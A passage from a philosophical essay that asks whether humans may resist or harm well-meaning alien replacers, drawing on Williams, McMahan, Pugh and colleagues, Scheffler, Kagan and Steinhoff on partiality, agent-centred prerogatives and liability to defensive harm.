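In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues only for the reason to care about human beings. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, he says, we send all the help we can for that reason alone. We do not first check whether each of them is rational or self-aware, as we would have to if those properties were what mattered. He explains this habit by the same loyalty that his resisters appeal to. We seldom need to state that loyalty, but the aliens' arrival would force us to, much as a campaign for Basque independence makes loyalty to the Basques explicit.

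None of this shows what we may do to outsiders. Williams thinks that group loyalties can give people the sense of a life with "a rich and particular character". But he adds that those who respect such loyalties may rightly distrust the coercive rhetoric, the lies about differences and the violence that often go with them. He also allows that critics of speciesism are quite often right about particular policies towards animals. When he discusses fighting aliens who want to destroy us, he quotes a passage from Stirner that ends "I defend against him not my right, but myself", which a person with no loyalty to anyone could also say.

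Williams also notices that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and to favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans would be weaker than the replacers, which may be why "Defend humanity" sounds nobler in his story than it would as a justification for slaughtering animals. Weakness makes a group more likely to suffer wrongs, but it does not by itself entitle members to kill well-meaning strangers to preserve the group.

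In a memoir of Williams, his doctoral supervisor, McMahan attacks the appeal to loyalty. He accepts that special relations can strengthen our reasons to *help*. He has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger. But he argues that his reason not to *kill* someone is not substantially weaker if that person is a stranger.

McMahan says the same about species. We may have a stronger reason to help a human being with a severe cognitive impairment than to help an animal with similar mental capacities. But our reason not to torment or kill that human being would not be significantly weaker if he belonged to another species. If McMahan is right, a replacer's being nonhuman does little or nothing to weaken the reason against killing it.

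This criticism may only partly apply to Williams. His lecture contains no explicit argument that we may eat meat, and McMahan writes of the practices that Williams "presumably" wished to defend. The criticism does apply to a resister who thinks loyalty entitles her to use force.

She might answer that parents hurt people for their children's sake, as when a father knocks down a man who is attacking his daughter. But a passer-by may knock the man down too, so the permission comes from the attack and not from loyalty. We can test the resister's claim by imagining visitors from a third planet who have no ties to humans or replacers. If they may kill replacers to save human lives, then so may a human, and she does not need loyalty to justify it. If they may not, it is hard to see how being fond of the humans at risk could make the killing permissible.

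Loyalty can change how much we expect of someone who is already entitled to act. Few would blame the passer-by for deciding that the attacker is too dangerous to tackle, but a father who made the same decision would have failed his daughter. Loyalty to humanity could similarly explain why a human who is entitled to fight ought to take risks that the visitors from the third planet could reasonably decline. Whether she is entitled to fight depends on the ethics of self-defence.

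McMahan also objects that Williams never asks how close a relation it is to belong to the same species. McMahan thinks that a person's reason to help a stranger from his own country is not significantly stronger than his reason to help a foreigner, and he puts species membership alongside race, at the opposite end of the scale of closeness from parenthood. The comparison with race is contentious, but even people who reject it may agree that a stranger on the other side of the world has a weaker claim on them than their own children.

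### Partiality towards humanity

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) make the most careful attempt to find a respectable basis for species loyalty. They ask whether opponents of radical biological enhancement could defend human nature on the ground that it is *ours*, without claiming that it is especially good. Savulescu had earlier criticised Williams for, among other things, ignoring how arbitrary species membership is, and Grau has defended Williams against him. The 2016 chapter is more sympathetic to Williams's idea but also restricts it.

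A *reason of partiality*, as Pugh and his co-authors define it, is a moral reason that exists only because of an attachment we value for its own sake. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, it seems permissible to save your brother, although you would normally have to save two people rather than one. Partiality towards a large group is harder to explain, because we have never met most of its members. You could not justify saving one person over two by pointing out that he was of your race or sex and they were not. So partiality towards a group is defensible only if membership is valuable in some way.

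The philosopher John Cottingham suggested judging a form of partiality by whether it would have a place in most plausible plans for a flourishing human life. He thinks racial and sexual partiality fail this test, because the evidence suggests that people flourish more without them. But by this test, racial partiality would have been acceptable if the evidence had come out the other way, which is a bad result. Pugh and his co-authors suggest that one could instead look for relationships that are valuable for their own sake, whether or not they make anyone better off.

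Before applying this idea to humanity, they return to Williams's burning building and suppose that everyone trapped inside is permanently unconscious. Most of the urgency of saving them disappears, which suggests that we were responding to *persons* and not to human beings as such. They then put a benevolent extraterrestrial, with all the capacities of a person, in another room. If you can save only one, and the human is permanently unconscious, they think you must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they find it plausible that you may save the human. Since the two are equal as persons, any reason for preferring the human must come from her relation to you.

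On this account, that relation is historical. Humans developed their distinctive abilities over a long, shared biological and cultural past. We share some of our past with chimpanzees, but not the part in which we acquired those abilities. Merely belonging to the same species has no moral importance on this view.

The resulting reasons are weak. Pugh and his co-authors say that they apply only once we have met our more stringent duties to persons of other species, and that those duties might even have *lexical priority*, so that no amount of partiality could outweigh them. McMahan, whom they cite, doubts that species membership has this kind of value at all, and thinks that if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. Pugh and his co-authors also note that Cottingham and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler are both sceptical about partiality for humanity, and admit that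 it may be speciesism under another name.

Shared history is also a difficult basis for loyalty to humans alone, because a newborn child inherits language and science without having helped develop them. Alien children raised among humans could inherit them too, so over a few centuries of living together, the line between those who share our history and those who do not would blur.

Even if the account is right, it gives the resister very little justification. In the burning building, one life is at stake on each side, nobody lit the fire on purpose, and the rescuer does not hurt the person she leaves behind. If there were two aliens in the other room, a preference that only breaks ties would no longer favour the human, although a brother on the pier might still come before two strangers. The replacers' better world is like a room with many more people in it. A resister who kills also harms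 someone, which the rescuer does not. If our duty not to kill a person of another species comes before partiality, then partiality cannot help justify killing one.

Pugh and his co-authors also discuss G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Suppose we could build a finer Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and using the same site. On Cohen's view, we might have sufficient reason not to do it. He also thought that things can matter because of their connection with us. A family may keep a battered dining table because a much-loved relative made it. Cohen said that both thoughts apply to human beings. They have a certain kind of value, and we have an additional reason to preserve them, "that they are us". He did not even want to eliminate all our bad features, because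 he conjectured that traits such as envy are part of the package we cherish.

This suits the resister better than the burning building does, because it is about replacement and concedes that the replacement would be better. But Cohen accepted that if the new thing is valuable enough, we may be right to bring it about, though we should also lament what we lose. Pugh and his co-authors suspect that Cohen's view might be only a bias towards the status quo. The view also gives only a reason to preserve something, which could justify a curator who loves the old pyramid in refusing to sign the demolition order, but not in shooting the builders.

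### How much worse an outcome may she choose?

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, gives the best-known account of a permission not to promote the best outcome. Consequentialists hold that everyone must always bring about the best available outcome, so the mother with one dose would have to cure the neighbours' two children. Scheffler thinks this demand can damage people's integrity, the fit between what they value and what they do, because they care about their own projects and attachments far more than the impartial value of those things would warrant. He rejects the crude remedy of letting people ignore morality half the time, because it would divide each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and would let the egoist do anything.

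His own remedy is an *agent-centred prerogative*, which lets each person give her own interests a certain amount of extra weight. Let *s* be what she would sacrifice by bringing about the best outcome, and let *d* be how much worse the outcome she prefers would be when everyone counts equally. She may choose the worse outcome if

*d* ≤ *M* × *s*,

where *M* is a fixed number. If *M* is zero, she must always choose the best outcome, and the larger *M* is, the more freedom she has. Scheffler says that the mathematical precision is artificial, but he thinks that common-sense morality involves rough weightings of this kind.

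Using the figures from Hong's swap of one human for ten supers, a resister who gives way loses 1 and the supers gain 1,000, so refusing makes the outcome worse by 999. Since giving way would mean a sacrifice of 1, she may refuse only if *M* is at least 999.

That number is less outrageous than it looks. Kagan observes in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* that most of us think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose losing the money would be a thousandth as bad for you as dying would be for the stranger. Keeping it then makes the outcome worse by 999 times what you would lose by paying, so you may keep it only if *M* is at least 999. Someone who thinks she may keep the money can hardly object that the resister gives herself too much weight.

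But whatever value we give *M*, some gain is large enough to exceed it. If the supers could get ten times as much well-being out of the same resources, the gain would be 10,000 and *M* would have to be at least 9,999. In general, she loses her permission to resist when the gain per human is greater than *M* + 1. A resister just within that limit would lose her permission if the replacers were a little happier or a little more numerous.

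Scheffler raises a possible way out in a footnote. He asks whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much is at stake for others, but leaves the question open. If dying is such a sacrifice, a human may always refuse removal or hide, no matter how large the gain from replacing her. But that protection would belong to her as an individual with a life to lose, so she could claim it without caring about humanity at all.

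### Whose sacrifice counts

These calculations concern one woman who refuses to be replaced, but Williams's resisters want to stop the whole plan. The arithmetic then depends heavily on whose losses they may count as their own. Suppose one resister can save all eight billion humans by sabotage. Stopping the plan makes the outcome worse by 999 units per human, or nearly eight trillion units in total.

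| Losses she may count as her own | Her sacrifice in yielding | *M* needed |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 1 | about 8 trillion |
| Hers and four relatives' | 5 | about 1.6 trillion |
| Everyone's, with a stranger's death counting as a hundredth of hers | about 80 million | about 99,900 |
| Everyone's, in full | 8 billion | 999 |

Loyalty to the species can therefore greatly reduce the *M* a saboteur needs. One who cares only about herself or her family would need an absurdly large *M*, while one who could count every human's loss as her own would need no larger an *M* than the woman who simply refuses to be replaced.

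Scheffler's formula refers to the agent's own interests, which raises the question of whether she may count other people's losses at all. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, thinks she may. He reads the permission as covering everything a person naturally wants, including someone else's well-being at the expense of the general good, so he speaks of a morality of *personal concerns* rather than self-interest. Scheffler himself includes commitments and personal relationships among the things a person may favour.

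But the last row of the table requires a resister to whom the death of each stranger on earth is as great a loss as her own. Nobody cares that much about strangers, and if McMahan or Pugh and his co-authors are right about how weak the tie is, nobody could defend doing so while caring so much less about the aliens. Even the row above, which needs an *M* of about 99,900, seems generous.

Bennett's reading also makes the permission depend on how strongly people want things. He suggests Scheffler needs to say that we may sometimes do what we want *much* more than promoting the best outcome, because giving up something we want only slightly more is hardly a burden. A fanatic would then have a wider permission to stop the plan than someone mildly fond of humanity.

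Whether the motive was good or bad would not matter either. Scheffler wants to exclude the projects of a sadist who tortures political prisoners, or of a mercenary who loves violence. Kagan points out that the formula does not exclude them, since it compares only the sizes of gains and losses. So a resister who loves humanity and one who loathes aliens would have the same permission if they had the same amount to lose.

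Kagan finds Scheffler's original wording garbled and restates the test so that *M* times the agent's gain must be at least as great as the loss *to others*. Scheffler uses a similar comparison in a later essay, "Prerogatives Without Restrictions". On this version, the woman who refuses needs an *M* of 1,000 rather than 999, because her own unit is no longer subtracted from the loss.

That difference is trivial, but the change of wording may matter in another way. Supers who never come to exist lose nothing. Read literally, the later test would therefore require the resister to consider only those who exist anyway, such as the replacers and the animals that humans harm, and she might then need only a small *M*. Scheffler was not writing about merely possible beings and may not have intended this. A resister who relies on this reading would also take back part of what we have granted, since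 she would treat most of the better world's advantage as if it gave her no reason to act.

### Kagan's objection

Suppose *M* is large enough for the resister's purposes. Kagan's main objection is that a permission of this size would also allow people to *do* harm. The test depends only on how great the loss is, not on whether the agent causes it or merely fails to prevent it. If you need not spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, it seems you may also kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. An *M* small enough to forbid the killing would also require you to spend the money to save the stranger.

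The replacers' case has the same problem on a larger scale. With an *M* of 999, a woman may kill ten supers to save her own life, since they would lose 1,000 units between them and she would keep 1. She may also kill a thousand human beings whose lives are as good as hers, because that too makes the outcome worse by 999. Any *M* high enough to permit the first also permits the second, which nobody who wants to defend humanity could welcome.

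In the later essay, Scheffler replies to Kagan at length, arguing that the sacrifices in the two $10,000 cases are not equal. Someone who murders his uncle gets the money along with fear, shame, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so he may be worse off overall. Someone who declines to save a stranger may feel some guilt, but he keeps money that was already his. Much less harming would therefore be permissible than Kagan suggests.

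This reply does not help much with the resister. She stands to keep her life, and her comrades might honour her for killing aliens, whereas a nephew who murdered his uncle for money would lose his friends. Scheffler also sees that his argument seems to reward psychopaths, because a man who can kill without a qualm loses less by killing. Likewise, a resister who had trained herself to feel nothing for aliens would be free to kill more of them than one who grieved for each.

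He also argues that a general practice of killing for private ends would have terrible consequences, even where a single killing might not, and that this could support a rule against such killing. The rule might condemn the resister, because a world in which every group felt free to kill outsiders to ensure its own survival would be dangerous. Or it might let her off, since a habit of fighting invaders who claim to know best would usually be good, even though she, unusually, knows that hers are right.

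Scheffler's last proposal is a *no-harm* version of the prerogative, which lets people give their own interests extra weight so long as they do not harm others in pursuit of an outcome that is less than the best. He suggests that rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and that they fit our ordinary ideas of agency. He admits that some people may find these reasons insufficient, but argues that accepting this restriction is not incoherent.

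The mother with the sick son could then keep her own dose but not steal her neighbours', which seems right. The result for the resister is strange, though. She could hide and refuse to cooperate, but she could not injure a replacer, since that would be harming someone to bring about a worse outcome. Yet the replacers could injure her, because Scheffler's theory always allows the act with the best outcome, even when it harms people. By assumption, removing humanity is that act, unless some gentler plan would be better still.

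He does not recommend this as a complete morality. He uses it to challenge people who believe in constraints to explain why they do, because he finds it puzzling that an act could be wrong even when it would prevent more acts of the same kind. But a resister who wants to say that the replacers may not kill humans needs such a constraint, and Kagan notes that adding a constraint against harming would also answer his own objection. The same constraint would protect the replacers from her, unless they have lost that protection or something else overrides it. Whether they have lost it depends on what they are doing to humans, not on how much she loves humanity.

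### Aliens, beneficiaries and unwilling humans

Loyalty does not justify killing benevolent agents, and it can even count against killing them. A resister who is loyal to humanity wants humans to survive, and killing replacers is at best a means to that. If the two species could keep apart under the non-aggression pact that Williams mentions, or if humans could hide or bargain, killing would achieve nothing that loyalty gives her reason to want. Nor would revenge once humanity is doomed. Loyalty cannot justify lesser injuries either, such as destroying the equipment that keeps the replacers alive and healthy, although a small injury is easier to justify on other grounds than a death.

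Loyalty probably also does not justify *denying the gain to those who would have had it*. Scheffler's prerogative may allow you to keep your $10,000, but it would be strange if it let you stop a richer woman from giving hers to the stranger. A resister has a stronger case, because part of what the replacers would give away is her own life, which she may defend without appealing to loyalty. But her sabotage might also stop them from doing good that takes nothing from her, such as treating diseases on other planets or protecting animals from one another. If she wrecked their whole fleet because part of it threatened humans, the patients on those planets could complain, and she could not answer them by saying that they were not her people.

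The animals that humans raise and kill would have a similar complaint if she won. By McMahan's argument, the fact that they aren't human does not weaken our reason not to torment them. So even if loyalty permits her to keep humans in existence, it does not permit humans to go on treating animals as before. Humans could themselves reduce the harms that partly supported the replacers' case. If Williams's aliens are right that human prejudices can't be reformed, she cannot promise that humans will stop, but she can still refuse to defend everything they do.

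Resisters can most easily overlook the limits of loyalty when other humans disagree with them. On Scheffler's view, a person may always bring about the best outcome, and she goes beyond her duty if she does so at great personal sacrifice. A collaborator who accepts her own removal would then be doing something admirable, or at least permissible. To condemn her as a traitor, the resisters would have to claim that people must favour their own kind, not just that they may. Bennett distinguishes these two claims. He notes that the first has defenders, and agrees with Scheffler that nobody needs it to answer the complaint that consequentialism is too demanding. Pugh and his co-authors also draw the distinction, and argue only that partiality for humanity may be permissible.

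A resister might say that belonging to a species carries duties, as belonging to a family does. Scheffler discusses obligations that people take on voluntarily, such as promises, and suggests that we might not be free to neglect them merely for our own advantage, although we could do so when that would make the outcome better. On this view, a volunteer who swore to defend a human city would do wrong if he ran away to save himself, but not if he left because he had come to think the replacers' plan was better. Nobody volunteers to be born human, however, so a person who never took an oath has no such obligation to the species.

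A duty to fight would not imply that anyone may *force* people to fight. Kagan, criticising a book by David Heyd on acts that go beyond duty, argues that it may be wrong for society to impose a sacrifice on someone even if he is morally required to make it himself. So resisters who conscripted the unwilling would need a further justification. States usually defend conscription by saying that everyone should bear a fair share of the burden of providing a common good. But the resisters would be making people risk their lives for an outcome that everyone knows to be impartially worse, and that some of the conscripts do not want.

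Kagan's point also applies to the replacers, because even if humans ought to make way for a better world, it does not follow that anyone else may remove them.

Williams's distrust of lies and coercive rhetoric also applies to how the resistance recruits. A resistance short of fighters would be tempted to tell recruits that the aliens are cruel, or that a better world is a fiction. Someone who fights because of those lies has not chosen to put humanity first. The resisters also claim to be loyal to human beings as such, so they would struggle to explain why that loyalty does not extend to the humans they deceive or force to the front.

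Punishing collaborators raises the same difficulty, and the answer should depend on what each of them has done. Some refuse to fight, or argue in public that humanity should go. Others volunteer to be the first to leave, which kills nobody else. Loyalty gives the resisters a reason to argue with these people and to mourn them, but not to imprison or shoot them. But a collaborator who leads the replacers to a cellar where forty people are hiding endangers people who have not agreed to die. They may have a case for stopping him by force, but it would rest on the danger he has put them in and would be equally strong if he were not human.

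## Deciding whether well-meaning replacers may be harmed because they lose their rights

A resister may have a case for stopping a man who leads the replacers to a hidden cellar, because he endangers the people in it, and the replacers endanger them more directly. In ordinary self-defence, an attacker becomes liable to defensive harm, so necessary and proportionate force does not wrong him. If the replacers are liable, a resister who shoots one of them to save her own life owes him no apology. But the attackers in the usual examples are malicious, confused or unlucky, and the replacers are none of these.

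McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when everyone could live, but liability gives no such reason. Calling the replacers liable would therefore not mean that they were wicked or that anyone should punish them.

### What it takes to lose a right

Philosophers test accounts of liability on *innocent threats*, people who endanger others without being to blame for it. The best-known example is Nozick's. You are at the bottom of a well, and a villain throws a man down it to kill you. The man's body will crush you unless you disintegrate him with your ray gun. In McMahan's example, a traveller's car breaks down at night, and he knocks at the nearest house to phone for help. He does not know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and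 may be nearby. The frightened resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think that you may kill the falling man and that the traveller may kill the resident.

On the *culpability account*, people become liable only if they are to blame for an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm. Neither the falling man nor the resident is to blame, so neither is liable. McMahan thinks this protects too many people. He imagines a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. The driver is blameless, but he chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone. McMahan thinks that if one of them has to die, it is fairer for it to be the driver.

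He therefore prefers a *responsibility account*, on which people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. The resident is liable because he knew he was threatening someone and so had to make sure that the threat was not unjust. The falling man is not liable because he did not do anything. A man who presses "send" on his phone, unaware that a villain has connected it to a bomb, is not liable either, because nobody could expect a phone call to endanger anyone.

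Thomson's *rights-based account* is broader. She holds that you lose your right not to be killed if you will otherwise violate someone else's, even if you are blameless and not acting at all. The falling man is therefore liable to be killed. Critics object that he has no more control over where he lands than a boulder does, and that a boulder cannot violate anyone's rights because it cannot have duties.

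Uwe Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, tends to agree with the critics but still thinks the falling man is liable. On his view, people have a general right to use necessary and proportionate force against any unjust threat, including falling rocks. The falling man has a right to life but no right to crush you. Since you cannot both survive, each of you loses the *claim-right* that would oblige the other not to interfere. You both keep a *liberty-right*, so neither of you wrongs the other by fighting, and the falling man would be allowed to use a ray gun too if he had one.

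The accounts differ most sharply over people who act with justification:

| What makes someone liable | Falling man | Mistaken resident | Justified replacers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for an unjust threat | No | No | No |
| Responsibility for an unjust threat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility, unless the act is justified (McMahan) | No | Yes | No |
| Being about to violate a right (Thomson) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
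| Posing an unjust threat (Steinhoff) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the falling man, the replacers choose what they do and could turn back. They also know exactly whom they will kill, whereas the resident mistakes someone for a murderer. If the better outcome gives the replacers a lesser-evil justification, which is far from certain, they are also right to act.

On the culpability account, well-meaning replacers are not liable to be harmed, because nobody is to blame for a justified act. On the responsibility account they seem to be liable, since nobody is more responsible for a threat than someone who plans it with full knowledge, unless their justification exempts them. Thomson wrote about people who violate rights, while justified threateners only infringe them. McMahan notes that her account was meant to be complete, so the omission of justified threateners suggests that they are not liable.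 Whether the replacers are liable therefore depends on whether a justification exempts the person who has it.

### The tactical bombers

McMahan designed his main example to isolate that question. Five airmen, who make every decision unanimously, are fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. If they bomb a target on the enemy's border, they will prevent soldiers from killing 100 innocent civilians, who are strangers to the airmen. But the explosion will also throw debris onto a village in the neutral country across the border and kill its five inhabitants. The villagers have an anti-aircraft weapon and can shoot the plane down first.

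McMahan adds assumptions to exclude other issues. The villagers are recluses with no special ties to one another, so none of them may do more in a neighbour's defence than the neighbour may do in her own. The bombing will not kill any enemy soldiers or hamper their war effort, so only the 100 rescues and the five deaths matter. There is no other way to save any of the 100. The villagers have not waived or forfeited their right to live, but the rescue is important enough to override it. They would have no duty to bring about their own deaths to save the civilians. Everyone knows all the relevant nonmoral facts, so the bombers are justified given the facts, the evidence and their own beliefs. McMahan leaves open whether they *must* drop the bomb or merely may, though he thinks his conclusion is more plausible if they must.

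The bombers save 20 people for each one they kill. (The online text is a proof on which McMahan has crossed out "17" and written in the correct ratio.) Most people would let a bystander divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The bombers create a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one, which may be worse, but McMahan suspects that the higher ratio more than makes up for this.

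Most people he has asked think the villagers may shoot, and he used to agree. His 2005 version had a single bomber, a group of civilians and no figures for the lives at stake. He argued there that people need not always submit to being wronged, even by someone whose act is justified. So the civilians could shoot the bomber down, the bomber could kill them first to protect himself, and outsiders had to stay neutral. By the 2014 chapter he distrusted his intuitions. He now thinks the reasons weigh, on balance, against letting the villagers shoot, though he does not claim to have decisive arguments.

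In both works he thinks the bombers are not liable. In 2005 he defended the villagers' shooting as a permissible wrong to people who had kept their rights, but he later gave up the claim that it was permissible. Whether it can be permissible to wrong someone in this way is a separate question.

### Why the bombers might keep their rights

McMahan first argues that if the bombers were liable, the villagers could kill them in self-defence, but the bombers could not defend themselves by killing the villagers. That would require some important moral difference between the groups. Yet even on the assumptions that most favour the villagers, both sides act with justification. The bombers attacked first, but they were justified in doing so.

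Liability would also affect what people outside the village may do. If the bombers have lost their right not to be killed in the villagers' defence, it seems that a stranger may kill them too, and that they may not resist him. McMahan finds this hard to accept, because the bombers are risking their lives to do what they have most moral reason to do, while the villagers are protecting themselves.

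Even the enemy soldiers could then shoot the plane down, although their own side's plan to kill the 100 made the raid necessary. McMahan imagines that some of these soldiers repent and can ensure that the 100 survive, but cannot tell the bombers this. The soldiers can either kill the five bombers or let the five villagers die. If the bombers were liable, the soldiers presumably ought to kill them, which seems wrong to McMahan. Someone could reply that the bombers have lost their rights against the villagers and neutral strangers but not against their enemies or allies. McMahan thinks this would be hard to explain and defend.

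McMahan's opponents offer a counterexample from tort law. A passer-by finds a diabetic in a coma who will die within minutes without insulin, so she breaks into a house across the street, whose owner is out, and takes some. She is justified, but the law would still make her pay the owner, so it seems that justified people can be liable for what they do. McMahan answers that having to pay for a justified act is different from having to put up with force that prevents it. If the owner had been at home and unwilling to help, he would not have been permitted to injure her to keep his insulin. McMahan also doubts that she owes the money. He thinks the diabetic, who benefited, should pay, and that making rescuers pay, let alone letting people attack them, would discourage rescue.

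### Steinhoff's reply

Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, argues that McMahan has overlooked an obvious difference between the two sides. The bombers infringe the villagers' rights by attacking them, even if the attack is justified, while the villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village.

He also thinks that liability does much less to justify harm than McMahan supposes. A liable person only lacks a right not to be harmed, and nobody has a reason to fell a 500-year-old oak merely because it has no right to stand. Suppose that Karl, whose father is a dictator, is about to slap you out of spite, and that the dictator will kill 100 innocent people if you defend yourself. Defending yourself would not wrong Karl, but you should still take the slap. So the bombers may be liable although neutral strangers have no justification for shooting them down. The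 villagers do have a justification, and people with special ties to them sometimes do too. The bombers are also justified in shooting back because their mission is so important, though they have no right of self-defence against the villagers.

Steinhoff's answer to the case of the repentant soldiers is convincing. If the soldiers can guarantee the safety of the 100, the raid is unnecessary, and necessity is one of McMahan's own assumptions. The bombers would no longer be justified in the fact-relative sense, so we cannot use the case to decide how to treat justified attackers.

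He is also right that the insulin case proves less than McMahan wants. Suppose the passer-by spitefully takes a much more expensive kind of insulin when the ordinary kind would do. She is not justified in taking it, but if stopping her would use up the time needed to save the diabetic, the owner should let her go. So the life at stake protects her, not her justification. The owner also stands to lose only some medicine, and how much force people may use to protect their property tells us little about how much the villagers may use to save their own lives.

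Steinhoff makes a more positive argument, from compensation, in *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2012). He says that bombers who maim the villagers owe them compensation, but villagers who shoot first owe the bombers nothing. He infers that the bombers wrong the villagers and not the other way round. He thinks American tort law supports him, and quotes the legal scholar George Christie, who could not conceive of an American court holding an innocent person liable for shooting someone who would otherwise have killed him. This is some evidence, but people's views about who should pay may reflect what is fair after an accident more than who had lost a right beforehand. McMahan's diabetic has done nothing to lose any right, and it still seems fair to ask him to pay.

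In Steinhoff's most troubling case for McMahan, 500 other villagers each have an anti-aircraft gun and try to protect the five, and the bombers can reach their target only by killing all of them. If villagers may not shoot at the plane, those who try pose an unjustified threat, which makes them liable on McMahan's responsibility account. Their deaths would then not count against the mission as innocent deaths do, and the bombers could kill 505 people to save 100. Steinhoff finds this unacceptable. McMahan could reply that liability comes in degrees and that people who defend their neighbours have a good excuse, but it is not clear that this would spare them if the mission required killing them.

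Steinhoff also objects, less convincingly, that McMahan deprives the villagers of their right to defend themselves although they have done nothing to forfeit it. But a man fleeing a murderer has forfeited nothing either, and he still may not kill a bystander to save himself, because a right to life does not include a right to kill anyone whose death would save you. The villagers are in the same position if the bombers have kept their rights, which is the point in dispute.

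Steinhoff's defence of liability also depends heavily on ruling out alternatives. He starts from the common view that the villagers may shoot, argues that no other explanation works, and concludes that the bombers must be liable. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that the villagers must not shoot, or someone who thinks that people may sometimes wrong a justified attacker to survive. So he shows that McMahan's strange consequences do not follow from liability alone, but he does not quite show that justified attackers are liable.

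### From the bombers to the replacers

If the replacers have a lesser-evil justification, humans are in a position like the villagers'. In both cases everyone knows the facts, the attackers act from moral motives, and the victims have not waived their rights. The replacers would be liable to harm on Steinhoff's view but not on McMahan's. But some of McMahan's assumptions don't hold for the replacers.

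The replacers want human beings gone, so if they kill people to achieve that, they intend the deaths rather than cause them as a side effect. McMahan notes that most people limit killing more strictly when it is intended than when it is only foreseen, even if it is the lesser evil. Saving twenty people for each one killed might therefore justify the bombers but not the replacers.

Steinhoff rejects this distinction. He argues that a man paid to kill a fly on an innocent person's forehead, who does it with a hammer, is as much a murderer as a man paid to crush the person's skull. Even if Steinhoff is wrong, the stricter limit only makes it harder for the replacers to be justified. It does not make justified replacers liable, because McMahan's exemption covers anyone whose act is morally justified in the fact-relative sense, however the killing comes about.

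One of Steinhoff's examples challenges that result. A sect from the jungle comes to a village each year to sacrifice two children, and we are to assume that this is justified, perhaps because extraterrestrial villains would otherwise torture huge numbers of other children to death. If the village sentinels resist, the sect will keep coming back and more villagers will die. Steinhoff allows that resistance might be a mistake, but insists that the men who come to cut the children's throats are still liable to attack. Most readers will probably accept this more readily than the claim that the bombers are liable. They might conclude that justification never protects anyone from liability, or that it protects only people who kill as a side effect. Neither McMahan nor Steinhoff takes the second position in this dispute, but it would suit a resister who thinks the bombers keep their rights but the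 replacers lose theirs.

*The gain may consist of new lives.* Each of the 100 civilians could object if nobody came to save them, whereas beings who never come to exist have no complaint. So it would be hard to argue that the replacers were *required* to act, and McMahan admits that his view is more plausible when attackers are required to act than when they are only permitted to. His worry about discouraging rescuers also does not apply, since nobody needs rescuing.

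The replacers might also benefit from the replacement themselves. McMahan distinguishes the passer-by from a diabetic who breaks in and takes the insulin for himself. The diabetic's reason is prudential, so McMahan thinks he would have to compensate the owner, though the owner still could not use force to stop him. Replacers who wanted the earth for their own descendants would be closer to this diabetic than to the passer-by, and they would be taking people's lives rather than their medicine. It would then be harder to believe that they are exempt from defensive harm.

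If removing humanity would instead rescue those whom humans harm, the comparison is closer. At the bombers' ratio, killing eight billion people would have to save 160 billion others. The animals that humans kill might reach that number, depending on how much an animal's death counts.

*Humans would not all be innocent villagers.* If the animals' suffering justifies the replacers, the humans responsible for it are more like the enemy soldiers. McMahan calls someone who threatens only liable people a *just threatener*, and thinks that liable people normally have no right of self-defence against him. Steinhoff makes a similar exception for those who took part in the aggression that provoked a justified attack. So a man who runs a cruel factory farm may be unable to claim that the replacers became liable by attacking him. A three-year-old can certainly claim this, and most adults fall somewhere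 in between. Even a farmer who is liable to *some* force may not be liable to death, if closing his farm would be enough.

McMahan allows only two effects to matter, the rescue and the five deaths. Removing humanity would also end everything that depends on there being human beings. If that loss matters in itself, the replacers need a stronger justification. But it probably does not make them more liable to be harmed, because the rights in question belong to individuals. Someone who murders the last speaker of a language also destroys the language, but he does not violate a stronger right to life than other murderers do.

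The loss of the species matters in two further ways. McMahan thinks that the diabetic should restore the owner to the position he would have been in, but nobody could do this for humans if no humans were left. And since the plan threatens everyone, many people might fight, as the 500 do in Steinhoff's example. If resisting justified replacers is wrong, everyone who fights risks becoming liable, and their deaths then count for less against the plan. So the more people fought, the easier it would be to justify removing humanity. This result is awkward for McMahan's view, and it gives someone who accepts his conclusion about the bombers some reason to hesitate about the replacers.

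### If the replacers are only mistaken

The replacers may have no justification. Perhaps new lives cannot make up for killing, or the replacers should have chosen a gentler plan, or a constraint protects people whatever the benefits. Then the replacers would be wrong about what they may do, although by assumption they are right about the outcome, and they would violate human rights, not merely infringe them. This would make them liable to harm on Thomson's and Steinhoff's accounts. They would also be liable on McMahan's account if they are morally responsible for the threat, since no justification would exempt them.

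Only the culpability account could protect well-meaning replacers, and only if their mistake is blameless. It might be, since they may have thought about the question for longer and more honestly than any human being. But if people are liable to harm only when they are to blame, a sincere fanatic could also escape liability, and the people he tried to kill could not then justify defending themselves on the ground that he was liable. This is a good reason to think that liability does not require blame.

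McMahan's mistaken attackers are wrong about the facts, or unlucky. The replacers' mistake is a moral one, so applying his account to them takes it beyond his examples. In McMahan's view, the resident comes close to escaping liability because he may have had almost no chance to discover the truth before he had to act. The replacers know they are threatening billions of people, and they have time to hear those people's objections before doing anything irreversible. On the other hand, the resident could have settled the matter by learning who was at his door, while no such discovery would settle what the replacers are allowed to do. Even so, they have chosen to act on a disputed moral view that puts other people at risk. If the driver is liable to harm because he knowingly took a tiny risk, it is hard to see why the replacers should not be liable for taking this one.

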